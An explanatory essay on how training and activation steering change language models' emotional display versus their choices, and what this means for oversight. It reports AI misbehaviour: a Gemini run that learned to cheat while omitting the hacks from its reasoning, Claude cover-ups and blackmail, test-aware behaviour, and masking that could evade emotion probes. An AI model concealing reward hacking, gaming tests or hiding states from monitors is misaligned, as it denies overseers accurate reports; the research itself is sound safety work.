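Gemma 4, Google's next model, appears to recover from distress as well as avoid it. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) put it through the same rejections. Its frustration rose over the conversation, but far less than Gemma 3's, and it never deleted itself. They then replaced its first six replies with frustrated ones. Gemma 3 had carried on in the same tone, but Gemma 4's frustration scores fell sharply, though they stayed somewhat above normal on the maths puzzles.

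Unlike Gemma 3, Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it replies. Dhoot and colleagues scored the two parts separately and found that the replies grew more frustrated while the reasoning stayed dispassionate. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both together. The error bars were wide, so the difference may not be real.

A model that masked its frustration would sound calm in its replies and upset in its reasoning. If Gemma 4 sounds more upset in its replies than in its reasoning, it shows the opposite pattern, and it may be expressing distress because the situation seems to call for it. However, Google might also have trained the model to leave frustration out of its reasoning, in which case calm reasoning would be weak evidence that the model is calm. Dhoot and colleagues don't know what Google changed between the two models, and they raise the possibility that training merely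 stops a model from putting frustration into words.

### Steering during training

DPO and consistency training work on text and don't directly control the internal changes. Another method works on the activations during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They built each one from a model's answers when it was told to show the trait or to avoid it. When they fine-tuned models on data that encouraged bad behaviour, the models' activations shifted along these directions. The size of the shift correlated strongly (.76 to .97) with how much of the trait a judge saw in the models' answers afterwards.

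To prevent the shift, the researchers steered the model towards the unwanted trait while training it. A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose fitting the training data requires the activation to move 3 units along the sycophancy vector. Normally, training changes the weights until they produce the full shift. If the researchers add those 3 units by steering, the model already fits the data, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. When they remove the vector after training, the shift returns to 0. If they had added only 2 units, the weights would have learned to supply the remaining 1, which would have stayed after the vector was removed.

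In their experiments, this limited the growth of the trait and did less damage to general ability than training normally and subtracting the vector afterwards. It also gives researchers a prediction they can check inside the model, which DPO doesn't. But the experiments still measured the outcome mostly by a judge's ratings of written answers. The method also depends on the vector capturing the trait itself. If the vector captured only a sycophantic way of talking, training could still teach the model to give in to users, but in a less flattering tone.

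### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Google reports a clear case of training that changed a model's words but not its conduct, though it concerns cheating rather than emotion. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which says that the run was small and not part of any released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less common, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

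If the model began with 100 hacks and their number rose in line with those features, silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the whole increase was in hacks the model didn't mention. It mentioned its hacking nearly as often as before but in fewer words, so anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

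Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. That suggests developers can avoid the problem by penalising only the final answer. However, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on toy tasks, found that a model penalised for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also left the admission out of its reasoning. Google's run was closer to ordinary training, but one comparison isn't enough to show how often penalising the answer also changes the reasoning.

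Models also differ in how easily they can separate their reasoning from what they do. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this best. Soligo and colleagues offer the reassurance that Gemma 3 seems incapable of managing its output, but this may not apply to the newer, related Gemini models.

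In Google's run, a shortcut could presumably still earn a good score as long as the model didn't talk about it, so training favoured silent cheating over both honest work and open cheating. DPO on Gemma instead rewarded calm answers to puzzles, and hiding frustration earned nothing more than being calm. Masking should therefore be a bigger risk when developers train emotion out of an agent that is also rewarded for what the emotion leads it to do. For example, if a coding agent earns reward for passing impossible tests by cheating but loses some of it for sounding desperate, it might learn to cheat while sounding calm.

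### Suppressing a thought and suppressing its expression

In its work on Claude's emotion vectors, Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. It calls this a learned form of deception that could spread to other behaviour. Soligo and colleagues similarly warn that a more capable model trained with their own method might learn to hide something like anger at a user and still act on it. Developers would then lose a sign that something was wrong.

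In an online discussion of the Gemma study, one reader objected that this relies on a folk belief about people. According to the reader, a large body of research shows that training people to suppress angry, anxious or depressive thoughts generally helps them, with benefits that last for months, while venting tends to make angry people angrier. The reader limited this claim to keeping the thoughts out of one's mind, since the evidence on merely not expressing them is more mixed.

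That qualification matters because Anthropic's warning concerns the expression of emotion, not the thoughts behind it. In Gross's film experiment, people who hid their disgust reported feeling as much of it as people who didn't. Suppressing the thought is closer to deep acting, since it targets a source of the emotion.

The reader wasn't sure how to draw this line in a language model, which thinks in the same text it speaks in. Another participant replied that models can also plan inside the computation for a single token, without writing anything. Both are partly right, and the experiments suggest when each point matters. Gemma's distress depended heavily on reading its own earlier distressed replies. Training it not to write such replies interrupts this process, so in this case suppressing the expression also suppresses part of what corresponds to the thought. In Google's run, the model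 could evidently take shortcuts without discussing them, so it kept taking them after the discussion was removed.

One way to test whether training a calm manner would improve a model's conduct is to delete the emotional text from its context without training the model. If conduct improves when the model can't see what it wrote, training it not to write that text should help for the same reason. If conduct stays the same, the cause lies elsewhere, and the training would only hide it. Soligo and colleagues hid Gemma's replies from it, but they measured its tone and not its choices.

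Soligo and colleagues would prefer developers to prevent the instability during the original training rather than patch it afterwards. Their comparison of three model families suggests that this is possible. Before instruction training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts of distress. Instruction training then made Gemma express more distress and the other two less. When the researchers gave each model the neutral beginning of a reply to an impossible puzzle, Gemma went on to express high frustration 6 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent before instruction training, while Qwen and OLMo never did. But the researchers took internal readings only from Gemma, so their data can't show whether OLMo's internal state is also calm or only its writing.

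## What a gap between display and choice means for deception and oversight

A model that sounds calm while it takes a reckless step misleads anyone who judges it by its tone. This is deception in the usual sense only if the model has something like an aim, so that it sounds calm because of what that will lead the observer to believe. The difference matters for oversight because an overseer can check a misleading tone against other evidence, but a model that aims to mislead may tamper with that evidence too.

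### Three kinds of mask

Suppose an airline's model marks a passenger as rebooked when there is no seat, then tells him soothingly that everything is settled. The airline may have caused the soothing tone by steering the model towards calm or asking for calm in the prompt. If so, passengers with real seats should get the same tone, and it should disappear when the airline removes the steering vector or the instruction. Any aim to mislead with that tone would then be the airline's, and the airline may only have wanted polite replies.

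The model may instead have learned the tone because training rewarded soothing replies and nobody checked the bookings. The tone then comes from the weights, so there is no steering vector to remove. The best evidence for a learned mask would come from a second training run without the reward. Google used a similar comparison to link its model's silence about shortcuts to a penalty on written reasoning. A learned mask should also appear when the passenger can't be fooled, for example because he can see the seat map.

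Strategic concealment depends on what the observer knows. A researcher could keep the false booking the same in every conversation and change only whether the passenger can see the seat map. If the model admits the mistake when he can see the map and glosses over it when he can't, it is adjusting its display to what he could find out. But training could also have produced this pattern as a habit, for example by punishing only the lies that graders caught. To show that the model has something closer to an aim, the researcher would have to find its representation of what the passenger knows, alter it, and see whether the reassurance changes. Anthropic tried a similar intervention on Claude Mythos Preview when it inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested.

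The clearest published candidates for strategic concealment are the two cover-ups by early versions of that model. In one of them, the widened confidence interval didn't help with the task and only makes sense as a way to influence what a reader would think. Claude's composed cheating under desperation steering doesn't qualify on the evidence so far, because Claude is usually composed and nobody has shown that it stayed composed to hide anything.

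### Setting report against conduct

Steering can make a model's reported risk-taking diverge from its actual risk-taking. In the third experiment of their risk study, Kocielnik and colleagues steered four open models to move the two in opposite directions, and succeeded in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. When they steered the two to move together, they succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. It made little difference whether they wanted a model to claim more risk than it took or less.

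The models differed in how much harder it was to steer behaviour and self-report into conflict than into agreement. In Qwen, steering succeeded 89 per cent of the time either way. The success rate for conflict was lower by 6 percentage points in OLMo, which could be chance, 10 in Llama and 29 in Ministral. Part of the gap came from a weak link between behaviour and self-report. Conflict was harder to produce where steering a model's behaviour also shifted its self-report slightly in the same direction.

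An attempt counted as a success if both scores moved in the intended directions. Two scores moving at random would do this about a quarter of the time, so the result is well above chance. But even small movements counted, so the result doesn't mean that the models described themselves as timid and then bet everything.

The worrying case for an auditor is a model that reports caution but gambles. Someone with access to a model's weights could produce one by steering, and a questionnaire-based audit would pass it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore call self-report a weak and "tamper-prone" signal of behaviour. Agreement between report and conduct isn't very reassuring either, since the same person could produce that by steering too. But a user can't make this kind of change through a chat window, and the experiment gives no sign that a model would do it to itself.

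### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

A human surface actor usually knows that what she feels differs from what she shows. The clerk at the rebooking desk can later tell a colleague that she was furious, and Gross's students who hid their disgust still reported it afterwards. If a steered model could also report such a gap, an overseer could detect it by asking.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) tested this on Claude models. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then added a vector for one of 50 randomly chosen words and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted only if the model reported an injection and named the right concept before the word had appeared in its own text. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the concept from what it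 had just written.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In most of its failures it simply denied detecting an injection, but in some the denial mentioned the injected concept. With a vector for "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

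A model could pass this test by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that its activations had been edited. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, checked for this by adding trials that left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done reasonably well on Lindsey's version, often classified these trials as injections. They still couldn't tell the prompt trials from real injections when "someone manipulated the text" was an available answer.

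This is a good objection to the open models' results, but it is less clear that it applies to Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected over the same words, so it had some ability to separate text from injection. But even a model that notices an injection may not be able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models detect an injection more readily than they identify it. An overseer would then learn that something was wrong but not which emotion or other concept had been injected.

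Some of the silence about injections seems to come from training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of Gemma 3 27B trained only to predict text claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, preference training was the first stage that brought false alarms close to zero while leaving some correct detections. The paper traced Gemma's ability to detect injections to features that respond to a disturbance by switching off other features that normally make the model answer "no".

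They then removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests. Correct detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Refusal training had apparently also taught the model to deny having anything to report, even when it did. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a Qwen model, which denied injections in its answers although its middle layers carried a signal of them that faded towards the final layers.

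### A state that drives choices and goes unreported

The most relevant test for emotion is in Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). He used a "pain" direction from earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, built by contrasting descriptions of pain with matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. He added it to Llama and Qwen models while they answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. He compared their answers with those from unsteered runs, runs steered with random directions that disrupted the output equally, and runs in which the model saw only the text it had written under steering.

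Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Yet the state was easy to find and affected what the model did:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Model names the injected pain (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0% |
| Probe tells pain from sadness just before the model reports (all models) | 98–100% |
| Model deletes the user's photographs instead of turning on a lamp, under pain (Qwen2.5-32B) | 80–83% |
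| The same choice under sadness (Qwen2.5-32B) | 16–29% |

In most of these trials, Ferrara had stopped steering before the model gave its report, so he also tried leaving it on while he asked. At about the strength used in the earlier work, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of reports. Sadness and fear affected the reports slightly more. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the steered model named the injected emotion more often when asked about itself than about someone else's neutral passage.

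"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:", steering produced words such as "guilty" and "stupid" but no words for physical pain, so a model might have been right not to call this state pain. But a wrong name can't explain why, in 78 to 100 per cent of their reports during steering, the three models without special training said that nothing had changed.

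The models' other writing showed the effects of steering more clearly than their self-reports did. Ferrara had an unsteered copy of each model read answers written under strong pain steering, presented as someone else's. The copy recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the model, and often recognised sadness in the rest. Tone and self-report both count as display, but steering changed the tone while leaving the self-report mostly unchanged. An overseer may therefore learn more by having another model read the text than by asking the model that wrote it.

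A steered model may also take responsibility for output that someone else caused. Lindsey forced the word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, and Claude later called it an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. If the same happens with choices, a steered model might defend a decision that the vector produced, without trying to mislead anyone.

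One possible explanation is that only part of a model's activity is available for reporting. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes such a part. In a commentary on that paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities between this part and the reportable contents of the human mind. The pain direction might lie outside this part and still affect choices, but nobody appears to have checked.

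Information can also sit in a model's activations without the model having learned to use it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. Early in training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance. A probe could beat chance even in a network with random weights. The released base model, which had been through all of pretraining and some further training, was right 89.6 per cent of the time when the researchers disturbed layer 0, but only 37.7 per cent when they disturbed layer 6. Passing or failing one such test is therefore little evidence of how a model will do on another.

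### Noticing is not resisting

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. But the models tested for resistance couldn't use this ability to counter steering, and were easier to steer after the training. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 39.6 per cent of the time, up from 14.1 per cent before the training. This is partly because untrained models tend to write nonsense under strong steering, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

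A model's ability to detect steering could make oversight harder as well as easier. Safety researchers steer models partly to bring out hidden behaviour, and a model that recognised the steering could behave differently during the test. Lindsey makes the related point that better introspection might help a model deceive.

But a model doesn't need introspection to deceive someone about its actions. To hide that it deleted a file, it only has to know that it did, and its transcript records the deletion. The poor results on detecting steering are a reason to distrust a model's reports about its own state, but they don't suggest that it can't conceal what it has done.

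### What overseers can watch

Steering can change both a model's display and its choices, only its display, only its choices, or neither. An overseer can watch the model's tone, self-reports, written reasoning, activations and actions, but each of these misses some of those four outcomes.

| Signal | Outcome it misses | Outcomes it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Choice only | Display only, and display with choice |
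| Self-report | Choice only, and display only when the model doesn't report its change of tone | Display only, and display with choice |
| Written reasoning | Choice only, when the model leaves out what moved it | Display only, and display with choice, if the reasoning just sounds more emotional |
| Internal probes | Any change outside the directions they cover | Potentially all four, since a reading can change whatever the model then writes or does |
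| Actions | Display only | Choice only, and display with choice |

Overseers can distinguish all four outcomes by looking at tone and actions together, without access to the model's activations. But they see an action in a log only after the model has taken it, which is too late to prevent an agent from deleting a customer's records. They can observe actions earlier by testing the model before release, but the model may detect the test.

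In its recent system cards, Anthropic tries to measure this using the model's internal readings. In the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examines these readings and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link a state, such as the model's awareness of a test, to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score for test awareness, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

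Under this scoring rule, a state must be connected to something the model does to score above 5, however high the probe reading. But a judge's opinion that a state shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the state and checks whether the choice changes. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives almost no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. If models act more carefully when they suspect a test, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

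### Emotion probes as an early warning

Probes appeal to overseers because a reading can change before the model acts. Anthropic proposes watching for spikes in desperation or panic, during training or in use, and checking the model's output more closely when they occur. It argues that this could work better than a list of forbidden behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations that nobody thought to list. Desperation readings rose before Claude's blackmail and some of its cheating, which gives the idea some support.

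Even a fairly good probe would produce mostly false alarms if misconduct were rare. Suppose that a coding agent cheats in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and that a probe flags 80 per cent of those sessions and 10 per cent of the honest ones. The probe would raise 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be correct. That rate might be acceptable if an alarm only sent the transcript to another model for review, but not if it stopped the agent's work.

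Peiris raises the more serious objection, that emotion probes may not register anything while a model calmly conceals something. An overseer who took a low reading on a desperation probe as a sign of safety would be worse off than one who had no probe and checked the files. A related problem is that pleasant emotions preceded the destructive actions in the Mythos Preview tests. A monitor tuned to desperation would have tracked the wrong emotion, and one that flagged every relaxed reading would often go off during ordinary work.

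Readings can also depend on who is asking. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a June 2026 commentary on LessWrong, reports that Claude Mythos 5's emotion probes showed more joy and less fear when a question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The internal reading changed, not just the words, and a friendly introduction could have that effect simply because emotion vectors follow the text at hand. The change may therefore not be an attempt to impress an inspector, as it would seem to be in a person.

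Models also have some control over their internal representations. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The models represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, though still more strongly than when he didn't mention it. This suggests that a model could lower a probe's reading if it had a reason to, though what these models did falls well short of evading a probe. Overseers therefore shouldn't treat probes as immune to masking.

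An emotion probe is most useful as one reason among several to look more closely at a transcript. It would help more if it ran alongside probes for concealment and for features of the situation, and if the overseer had measured how often each one fires during honest work. Developers should still check what the model did even when a probe doesn't fire.

### What to check, and what it costs

After any steering or training meant to change a model's manner, developers should measure what the model does as well as how it sounds, including on tasks unrelated to the emotion. Steering Llama towards joy made it more likely to answer harmful requests, which nobody would have found by rating how joyful it sounded. The main difficulty is the number of runs required. If steering cut the rate of harmful actions from 5 to 3 per cent, a developer would need about 1,500 runs with steering and 1,500 without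 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Random-direction controls add more runs, and for an agent each run may take hours.

Anyone who wants to rely on a model's self-reports should test whether those reports and the model's behavior share a cause. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest two easy checks. The first is whether the directions that change reports overlap with those that change behavior, and the second is whether a vector still has its effect when surface cues are removed. Overlap would be some evidence of a shared cause, but a lack of overlap wouldn't rule one out, because later layers can combine separate directions. Both checks require the model's weights, which outside auditors of the leading commercial models don't have, so they would need the developer's cooperation.

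Developers could instead train models to report their states. Models that Ferrara trained on 80 tasks named the injected emotions correctly on every new task, but models trained on some states named entirely new ones at most 6 per cent of the time. Such training can also have other drawbacks. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect steering, its score on a school maths test fell from 82.8 to 13 per cent, although weakening the change made by training restored some of the loss. Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1 to 23 per cent after training, even without steering.

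Developers should also avoid penalising honest expression of emotion. Anthropic prefers systems that show their emotion representations openly to systems that learn to hide them, and Google's accident with the reasoning penalty is a good reason to agree. But users may not want a booking assistant that panics, and expressing distress can also make a model less stable, since Gemma's own distressed replies made its distress worse. A reasonable compromise is to leave the written reasoning alone and ask for calm only in the reply, while checking that the reasoning doesn't stop expressing emotion too.

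The same advice applies to training a model to deny that it has internal states, which may suppress true reports along with false ones. But undoing the denial isn't enough by itself. Ferrara tested a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to stop denying feelings. When asked one form of the question, the model reported a pattern with no emotional character at least 90 per cent of the time, even in trials without any steering. Developers would also have to reward correct reports, and at present they can reliably check only reports of states that they have put there themselves.
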